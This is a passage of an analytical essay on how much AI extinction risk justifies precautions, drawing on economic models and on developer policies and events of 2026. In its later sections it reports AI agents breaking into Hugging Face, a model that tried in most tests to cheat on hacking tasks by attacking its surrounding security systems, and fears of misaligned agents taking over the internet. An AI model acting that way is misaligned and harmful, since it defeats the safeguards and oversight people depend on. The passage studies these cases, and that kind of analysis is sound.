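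This is good advice if the risk is either 5% or 90% and research can show which. Acting on the average of 47.5% would mean forgoing the costly precaution, which would be a mistake if the risk is 90%. If the outcome depends mostly on what people later decide to do, research can't show which figure is right, and funders would do better to try to influence those decisions.

### How much of the risk an action removes

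One commenter under *Precise P(doom)* pointed out that the most important risk may not be the best one to work on, because people have to multiply a risk's importance by how much they can change the risk. Although *p* and *r* have equal weight in the formula, *r* can matter more in practice.

*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) allows for treatments that sometimes fail, and gives the lowest probability of success at which a treatment is worth giving. The equivalent for AI is the smallest share of the risk, *r*, that a precaution must remove to be justified, which is *C*/(*pL*). At a risk of 5%, a precaution that costs 100 units would have to remove 200% of the risk, which is impossible. At 90%, it would have to remove only about 11%. A low estimate can therefore be enough to rule out a costly precaution, but with a high estimate the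 decision still depends on how well the precaution works.

The value of *r* can also be negative, because a precaution may backfire. Suppose a precaution costs 2 units and is equally likely to remove 30% of the risk or to increase it by 20%, for an average reduction of 5%. It is worth taking whether the risk is 5% or 90%, so learning which figure is right is still worth nothing. But if the overall risk estimate is 47.5%, learning whether the precaution helps or harms is worth about 48 units. The rule that cheap precautions need little theory therefore applies only to those that are unlikely to do much harm. If Ngo is right to worry that practical safety work might make things worse, that is a reason to study even cheap projects carefully.

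Uncertainty about *r* is a bigger problem for costly precautions. In Habbema's medical example, the benefit of treating a patient with a clot is eight times the harm of treating one without. If the doctor knew only that this ratio were between 5 and 15, the threshold could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%, and in that range the analysis wouldn't clearly favour either choice. Suppose people know only that a precaution would remove between 10% and 40% of the risk from AI. If it costs 2 units, the threshold is between 0.5% and 2%, and someone who puts the risk at 5% can ignore the uncertainty. If it costs 100, the threshold is between 25% and 100%, and even someone who puts the risk at 90% can't be sure that the precaution is worthwhile.

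Doctors estimate *r* from trials on groups of patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues assume that a treatment removes the same share of the risk however high the patient's risk is. This is often reasonable for a drug, but it may be badly wrong for AI. Suppose a safety research programme would remove half of the risk in a world where alignment is fairly easy and the risk is 5%, but only 2% of it in a world where alignment is nearly impossible and the risk is 90%. The programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points in the first world and 1.8 in the second. If it costs 20 units, it is worth funding only in the safer world, so someone who became more pessimistic might rightly stop supporting it and campaign for a ban instead.

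To estimate *r*, people need to understand both AI systems and the institutions around them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that anyone who decides whether to deploy an advanced AI system should have to demonstrate this understanding. The decision-maker would have to explain the system and its surroundings, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why she framed the decision that way. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

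They found that when the stakes are high, the supporting argument has to be far more detailed, and probably no single person can understand all of it. When people can't measure the system directly, evidence has to support the theoretical arguments instead. Any simplification has to be "true enough" for the decision. By that standard, a single rough figure for *r* might be enough to decide on a precaution that costs 2 units but not on one that costs 100. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands these things but haven't yet given them to anyone.

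On one view, people need enough understanding to justify deploying a system, and also to justify not deploying it. The threshold formula obscures this symmetry because it treats the precaution as an action that needs justification and everything else as a default that doesn't. If nobody understands enough to justify either choice, the formula doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof.

### Choosing without a single probability

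Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how probable its possible futures are. Climate policy has faced this problem for decades. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that trying to predict the future in such cases can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. He recommends robust decision-making, a method for improving decisions without relying on better predictions.

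The analysts start with a plan and use a computer to simulate how it would do in thousands of possible futures, without having to say how probable each one is. They look for what the futures where the plan fails have in common, then revise the plan and test it again. They may also choose warning signs in advance and decide how to respond to each.

A common way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a government can do nothing, act now, or prepare and wait. Acting now costs 100 units and removes 60% of the risk. Preparing costs 10 units. If warning signs then show that the risk is high, the government spends another 100 units to act, but acting late removes only 55% of the risk.

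| Plan | Expected total loss if the risk is 5% | Expected total loss if the risk is 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 900 | 440 |
| Act now | 120 | 460 | 70 |
| Prepare and wait | 60 | 515 | 55 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should prepare and wait, and it can conclude this without deciding how probable either level of risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

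The method still requires a good deal of understanding of other things. Preparing and waiting works only if the warning signs are reliable and appear early enough. If delayed action removed less than about 53% of the risk, acting now would have the smaller maximum regret. Yudkowsky expects the first clear sign to come too late, in which case preparing and waiting is little better than doing nothing. The choice between acting now and waiting therefore depends on how quickly AI will improve and whether people will notice the danger, and people who argue about P(doom) disagree about those questions too.

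In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a related approach. They argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it down. But for someone who thinks that nearly every path to superintelligence ends in extinction, stopping may be the only way to have any long-term options, so even this strategy depends on an assumption about the size of the risk.

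Simulations have to leave out most futures. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, points out that the number of combinations of choices, evidence and explanations grows far too quickly for anyone to examine them all. One reason to leave a future out is that it seems too improbable to matter. For example, requiring a plan to work even if an asteroid hit next month would make the plan very different. The method avoids a precise P(doom), but analysts still need a rough idea of which dangers are probable enough to include.

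## Where the threshold falls when costs and benefits are counted

Refusing to build advanced AI would remove its risk, but people would also lose its potential benefits. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for those benefits, and their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%. The answers differ mostly because researchers count different things as benefits and value them differently. Different theories of AI don't explain the range, because the calculations leave the actual probability of catastrophe open.

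### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a simple case in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (He made up the risk figure to show the trade-off.) People should keep using the AI until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = yearly growth ÷ yearly risk

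In the United States, a year of life is usually estimated to be worth about $250,000, and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio of the two is about 6. The gamble is worth starting because this ratio is below the threshold of 10. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a coefficient of 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years,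 when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is only 5, so they shouldn't start at all with either coefficient, and the same is true of any yearly risk above about 1.7%.

Jones's other model is easier to compare with P(doom), because the whole risk comes at once when people adopt the AI. The highest acceptable risk is then

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare if the AI turns out to be safe)

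He assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. With a coefficient of 2, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, and a year with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. Total future welfare, with later years counting for less, is 325 units without AI and 341.7 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would raise welfare only to 350 units and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%. For the AI that brings 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is 1.9% with a coefficient of 3 and 35% with a coefficient close to 1.

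Medical progress changes these results a great deal. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, welfare at a coefficient of 2 would rise to about 458 units and the limit would rise to 29%. This is because extra wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable, while an extra century of comfortable life is worth about as much as the first.

The limit also depends on how well people would do without AI. If the economy stopped growing without it, the 4.9% limit would rise to about 12%. Houlden (2024), extending *The AI Dilemma*, likewise found that allowing for growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

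### A much stricter limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* makes a similar comparison for an imaginary planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare. Its main example has a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% a year, and growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without it. The planner would go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion give 0.28%.) This limit is about 45% if risk aversion is 1 and about 0.001% if it is 2. The growth rate matters much less, since cutting it from 30% to 5% lowers the limit only from 0.28% to about 0.11%.

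The limit is much lower than Jones's, even though the planner expects faster growth and is less averse to risk than in his 4.9% example, because life is valued much more highly. The published results seem to imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth anything. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, people would already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest well-being wealth could give them. One year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $17 million at Jones's figure of $40,000 a year. If it were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, and nothing else changed, the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 16%.

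Jones bases his figure on what people and governments pay to avoid small risks of death, so it has better support. The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that only a tiny risk is acceptable, but it does show that a model can produce almost any limit if the modeller is free to choose how good life already is.

The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI systems took over, because at a 3% discount rate later centuries count for almost nothing. Few people would agree, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary discounting works for questions about extinction.

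### Paying to reduce the risk

People could also build the AI and spend money on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. He assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

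For the United States, that would be more than $4 trillion a year, and the figure counts only people alive today. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

The result depends on how much risk the money removes, which nobody has measured. Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2% and the effectiveness of spending over a wide range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With his main assumptions, his formula implies that some spending is worthwhile once the risk passes about 0.24%. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the threshold would be about 1.2%. There may also be too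 few people who know how to spend that much money well.

A risk can be worth accepting even when reducing it is worth a great deal. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the planner with a coefficient of 1 would accept a 45% risk rather than give up AI, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk.

### Counting the deaths that delay would cause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

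Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that death rate, they could expect to live for about 1,400 more years. Launching the superintelligence raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit is 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives as well as longer ones, and if life after superintelligence were twice as good, the 33% would become 67%.

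This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. It is also sensitive to discounting, because most of the extra years are centuries away. With a 3% discount rate, the same comparison gives a limit of about 44%.

Bostrom's claim is about life expectancy, and he doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he set aside the goal of minimising existential risk, and that the best timing overall depends on other factors too. Besides living longer, many people alive today want their children to have good lives and the world to go on after them.

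He then drops the assumption that people must launch now or never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting a year makes a launch safer, but about 2.5% of people will die in the meantime. Suppose each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk:

| Risk now | Chance of surviving a launch now | Chance of living another year and surviving a launch then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 93.1% |
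| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |

At a 5% risk people should launch, at 50% they should wait, and at about 20% the choice makes hardly any difference. In Bostrom's own results, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and if research is very fast, because the work is soon done. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until AI is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

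The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, considers this an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is only partly fair, since under the model waiting is better when the risk is high and research is making progress. But the harm from waiting depends heavily on whether life can be extended without AI. If ordinary medicine reduced the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 0.5%, waiting would become worthwhile at a risk of about 5% instead of 20%. Bostrom recognises that better medicine would justify longer delays, but his model can't provide the probability of such medical progress, which matters a lot to the case for hurrying.

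### Why the thresholds differ

| Model | Assumptions | Threshold | What to do above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Risk aversion 2, 30% growth | 0.001% | Refuse AI |
| Jones, on spending | Money can remove half of the risk | 0.24% | Spend on safety |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Risk aversion 1.5, 30% growth | 0.28% | Refuse AI |
| Jones | Risk aversion 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | Refuse AI |
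| Bostrom, on waiting | Research removes a tenth of the risk each year | About 20% | Wait a year |
| Jones | As for 4.9%, but AI also halves the death rate | 29% | Refuse AI |
| Jones | Risk aversion near 1, 10% growth | 35% | Refuse AI |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Risk aversion 1, 30% growth | 45% | Refuse AI |
| Bostrom | People live for 1,400 more years instead of 40 | 97% | Refuse AI |

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. Jones considers a planner who discounts the future very little and an AI that would bring unlimited wealth at once. With a coefficient of 2, the low discounting reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the low discounting raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The birth rate in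 his model stays the same, so longer lives mean a larger population, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. Someone who cares whether humanity continues, but not how many people are alive at a time, has no reason to accept a 91% risk.

Changing the discount rate doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, lowering the rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the limit from 34% to 88% if the coefficient is 1, since rapid growth keeps adding to well-being for as long as it lasts. With a coefficient of 1.5, the same change lowers the limit from 0.28% to 0.08%, because extra wealth soon stops mattering and a lower rate mostly gives more weight to the future that people could lose.

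Nearly all the thresholds for refusing AI also rest on the assumption that refusal is permanent, which makes refusal look worse than it would be if people could reverse it later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further before applying a calculation like his. Houlden added pauses to the model, and after he corrected an error in his code in 2025, a pause was the best option in some cases. Someone who would reject a permanent ban at a 20% risk might therefore support a delay at the same risk, if people would use the time to make AI safer.

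### Risks that other industries accept

The risks people accept from aircraft and nuclear reactors are much smaller. Huw Price put the risk in commercial aviation at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. When American and European regulators certify an airliner, they expect any system failure that could destroy it to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a different kind of goal, that a nearby resident's risk of being killed suddenly by a reactor accident should be at most a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans each year, so the goal came to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. Jones's limit of 4.9% is about 100,000 times higher.

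The benefits differ too, so this comparison doesn't necessarily show that the economic models are reckless. A passenger who can't fly can usually take a later flight or a train, and a country without nuclear power can burn gas. In the models, nothing else can provide what AI would. Heart surgery is a closer comparison for Bostrom's argument, because patients accept a risk of several percent when they expect to die without it. But surgery differs from AI in that the patients agree to the operation and nobody else dies if it goes wrong.

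Regulators could set such strict standards for aircraft partly because engineers can test the parts and learn from each crash. Like Price's limit, a limit of 1 in 2 million would amount to a ban on superintelligence. A ban could still be right, but its supporters would have to defend it by comparing its costs and benefits.

Price wants a stricter standard for AI because it could kill everyone, which is also a reason to think Jones's limits are too high. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. As he points out, many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his model recommends.

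### Why thresholds are partly political

People who agree about AI can still disagree about what a precaution costs, and therefore about its action threshold. Suppose the earlier precaution, with a cost of 100 units and a threshold of 50%, is a set of rules for AI companies. A legislator may think the rules would also prevent 90 units of harm from fraud, cyberattacks and sudden job losses. By her estimate, their net cost is only 10 units, so she should support them at any risk above 5%. If she thought they would prevent more than 100 units of such harm, she should support them even at zero risk of extinction.

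A colleague might expect the same rules to do 50 units of further damage by protecting large companies from competition and giving officials too much power. His threshold is 75%. If both legislators put P(doom) at 20%, she will vote for the rules and he will vote against them, without either being inconsistent. Their votes don't show that she expects doom or that he thinks AI is safe. Someone who already accepts regulation for lesser harms doesn't need a high P(doom) to support it.

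This works only for rules that would reduce the lesser harms. Reporting requirements and security standards might do so, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would do little about fraud that uses today's models, and it would forgo far larger benefits. Such a ban would still be justified only if the risk of catastrophe were substantial.

The threshold also differs between members of a society. In Bostrom's example, where each year of research removes a tenth of the risk, someone who expects to live for only five more years should want to launch unless the risk is above about 70%. A healthy 20-year-old, who has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year, should prefer to wait if the risk is above about 0.7%. Jones argues that poor people should be more willing to take the risk than rich people, because they gain more from extra consumption.

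The people who decide whether to launch advanced AI may accept more risk than others would. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, many of whom seem unusually willing to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people should accept more. It also warns that safety research could backfire as a result. For example, a developer who would accept a 30% risk of killing everyone won't launch a system with a 40% risk. If researchers lower the risk to 25%, he will launch it, exposing everyone to a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

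Democratic governments have to justify their choices to their citizens. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that these governments therefore can't base policy on the value of all future generations, because that argument would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and Jones's results on spending are consistent with this view.

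### Where current estimates would change the advice

These thresholds apply to the chance of extinction if people build the AI, so a P(doom) that includes the possibility that nobody builds it has to be adjusted first. If someone puts the risk by 2100 at 3% and the chance that anyone builds such an AI by then at 50%, her estimate of the risk from building it is 6%, which is above Jones's threshold of 4.9%. The models would also need a separate value for outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

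Disagreement about the size of the risk matters least when deciding whether to spend money on reducing it. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is above the 0.24% at which spending becomes worthwhile under Jones's main assumptions. People with higher estimates should usually spend more, but nearly everyone in the debate should spend something. The exceptions are people like Yann LeCun, whose estimate is below 0.01%, and people who think that money would achieve very little.

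The disagreement matters a lot for Jones's limit of 4.9%. The superforecasters' estimate is below it, the 10% median from the latest large survey of AI researchers is above it, and the estimate from the tournament's AI experts is close enough that the adjustment could determine which side it falls on. If AI would halve the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, which is between Hinton's 10 to 20% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The threshold of about 20% for choosing between launching and waiting a year also divides people who take the danger seriously.

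When the threshold is very low or very high, almost all published estimates lead to the same advice. Almost all are above the 0.28% limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*, so nearly everyone who accepts its assumptions should refuse to build the AI. Almost all are also below Bostrom's 97%, the level below which launching would raise life expectancy. Launching would therefore raise it for someone who puts the risk at 95% but not for someone who puts it at 99%, which is one of the few cases in which the difference between those two figures would change the advice.

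Two people could agree that the risk was 10% and still disagree about whether to build the AI, because they value wealth and life differently. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, raising the coefficient of risk aversion from 1 to 1.5 lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 45% to 0.28%. That is a change of about 8 bits on the log-odds scale, more than the distance between a P(doom) of 10% and one of 90%.

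## How developers and governments act without an agreed probability

AI companies and governments have acted on AI risk even though economists disagree about how much risk is acceptable and forecasters disagree about how much there is. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models and stopped training runs, and the US government held up the release of other models. They mostly explained these decisions by what a model could do or had already done, rather than by an estimate of P(doom).

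### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of some harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. A capability threshold is a limit on what an AI model can do before its developer has to add safeguards.

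Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these are defined in terms of the harm people want to avoid, and because a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to justify accepting whatever risk it later finds. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle a decision, and they worry that a strict limit would encourage companies to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those when deciding whether to train or release a model.

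Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that criminals use its model to cause a disastrous cyberattack. It thinks that 20 groups a year would try this with any model that can find unknown security flaws by itself. Its safeguards stop 99% of them, and 1% of those who get through succeed. The chance of a disaster is then about 1 in 500 per year, which is 20 times the limit. The company could make finding unknown flaws its capability threshold, and refuse to release a model that passes it until the safeguards stop 99.95% of the groups. But if the number of groups could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the safeguards might have to stop anything from 99.5% to 99.995%. The company can use the calculation to identify the dangerous ability and the safeguard to improve, but not to decide when the model is safe enough to release. It would have even less idea what numbers to use for a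 takeover by AI.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by their models' capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities. Developers' policies also set conditions for halting development if their safeguards are inadequate, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

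The newest proposals still use capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't include the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Capability is easier to measure than risk, but companies don't yet have a shared way to measure it.

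### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold called Critical. A model reaches this threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this threshold. Although it hadn't yet concluded that Astra had done so, it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

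Further restrictions followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI said it did this because of the early evidence about Astra and the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

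A "cannot rule out" rule makes ignorance a reason for caution. If a developer must be at least 95% sure that a model lacks a capability before ruling it out, any credence above 5% that the model has it triggers precautions. A developer that waited until it was 95% sure that the model *had* the capability would need about 8.5 more bits of evidence before acting than it would under the rule. The rule also gives developers a reason to test their models thoroughly, because they can't avoid the precautions otherwise. If precautions instead required proof of danger, a company that tested less would find less and could carry on.

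OpenAI uses similar reasoning for alarms during training. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 1 September, after less than a month of further testing, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August under new security requirements. It planned to release Astra soon but to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first.

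Crossing the threshold led to stronger safeguards but didn't stop the release. OpenAI justified the release by judging, without giving a number, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Part of the evidence was a test in which OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself after the Hugging Face attack, and a model that avoids one known form of misbehaviour may still misbehave in other ways.

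The episode is also a poor guide to dealing with the risk of extinction. OpenAI had strong test results before it said that it couldn't rule anything out, so it wasn't acting on ignorance alone. Its question was fairly definite, testers could answer it in weeks, and the precautions were manageable in the meantime. Nobody can rule out that superintelligence would kill everyone, and no test will settle the question soon, so a government that applied the same rule would have to forbid superintelligence indefinitely.

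### Conditions for stopping and conditions for continuing

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for this condition is that a lead raises *r*, the share of the risk that a pause would remove. If a company pauses without a lead, a rival may soon build an equally dangerous system. But the condition lets a company continue even when it knows its own safeguards are inadequate. If every company adopted the condition and none had a clear lead, none would have to stop.

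In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI instead proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended that AI developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

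According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's safety guidelines for training frontier AI, the company wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time, the run should pause automatically.

| Rule | When the developer has to act | What happens if nobody knows enough |
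|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The estimated chance of harm passes a limit | The decision depends on a guess |
| Capability threshold that requires proof | Tests show that the model has a dangerous ability | Work continues |
| "Cannot rule out" | Tests fail to show that the model lacks the ability | Precautions begin |
| Safety case | The developer can't show that the work is safe enough | Work stops |

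A developer that must make a safety case needs understanding to proceed but not to stop. A strict rule of this kind would require companies to have a tested theory showing that superintelligence wouldn't kill everyone, whereas Yudkowsky's critics ask him for one showing that it would. OpenAI proposed a weaker rule. It calls proper safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each stage of AI development and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The managers who could veto a training run would also work for the company conducting it.

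In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. If three layers each had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in only 1 of 1,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that a model is capable enough to defeat all of them, the chance of total failure is at least 5%. A safety case must therefore address what could make the layers fail together, which becomes harder as models become more capable than their testers.

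### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about AI systems that do AI research. They wrote that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will advance too quickly for people to understand or control the systems, but they didn't give a probability. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of AI research.

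The signatories ask for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign the letter without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it is time to act, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. The request also makes sense as a policy because an option to slow down, like the plan to prepare and wait in the earlier example, has some value at almost any plausible level of risk. The signatures show that many people in the industry think this option may be needed, but not how probable they think a catastrophe is.

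In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons, neither of which was a probability of extinction. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

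An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps to pace AI development. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman agreeing that the industry needs to slow its pace.

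Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, so his change of mind is partly about *r*. A person could keep the same P(doom) from 2023 to 2026 and still come to support a slowdown, because researchers can now use the time better.

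In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He said that the size of the risk depends on what people do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". The first claim is a good objection to an unconditional P(doom), and Yudkowsky has made much the same objection. But the second is itself an estimate, even without a number, and it needs as much support as any other low estimate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

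Eli Lifland thinks Amodei is wrong about what it would take to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he thinks the country should continue as slowly as it could without losing to China. Neither Lifland nor Amodei needs an exact P(doom) to make his case, but they disagree about how hard alignment is, and a theory of advanced AI would help to settle that disagreement.

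Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Under that rule the company continues unless it finds evidence that it should stop, whereas a strict safety-case rule would require evidence of safety before it continued. His legislative proposals are closer to the safety-case rule. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, they would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and let regulators block the training if they judged those risks unacceptable. Regulators would then need some idea of what counts as unacceptable, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide this.

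### The governments' response

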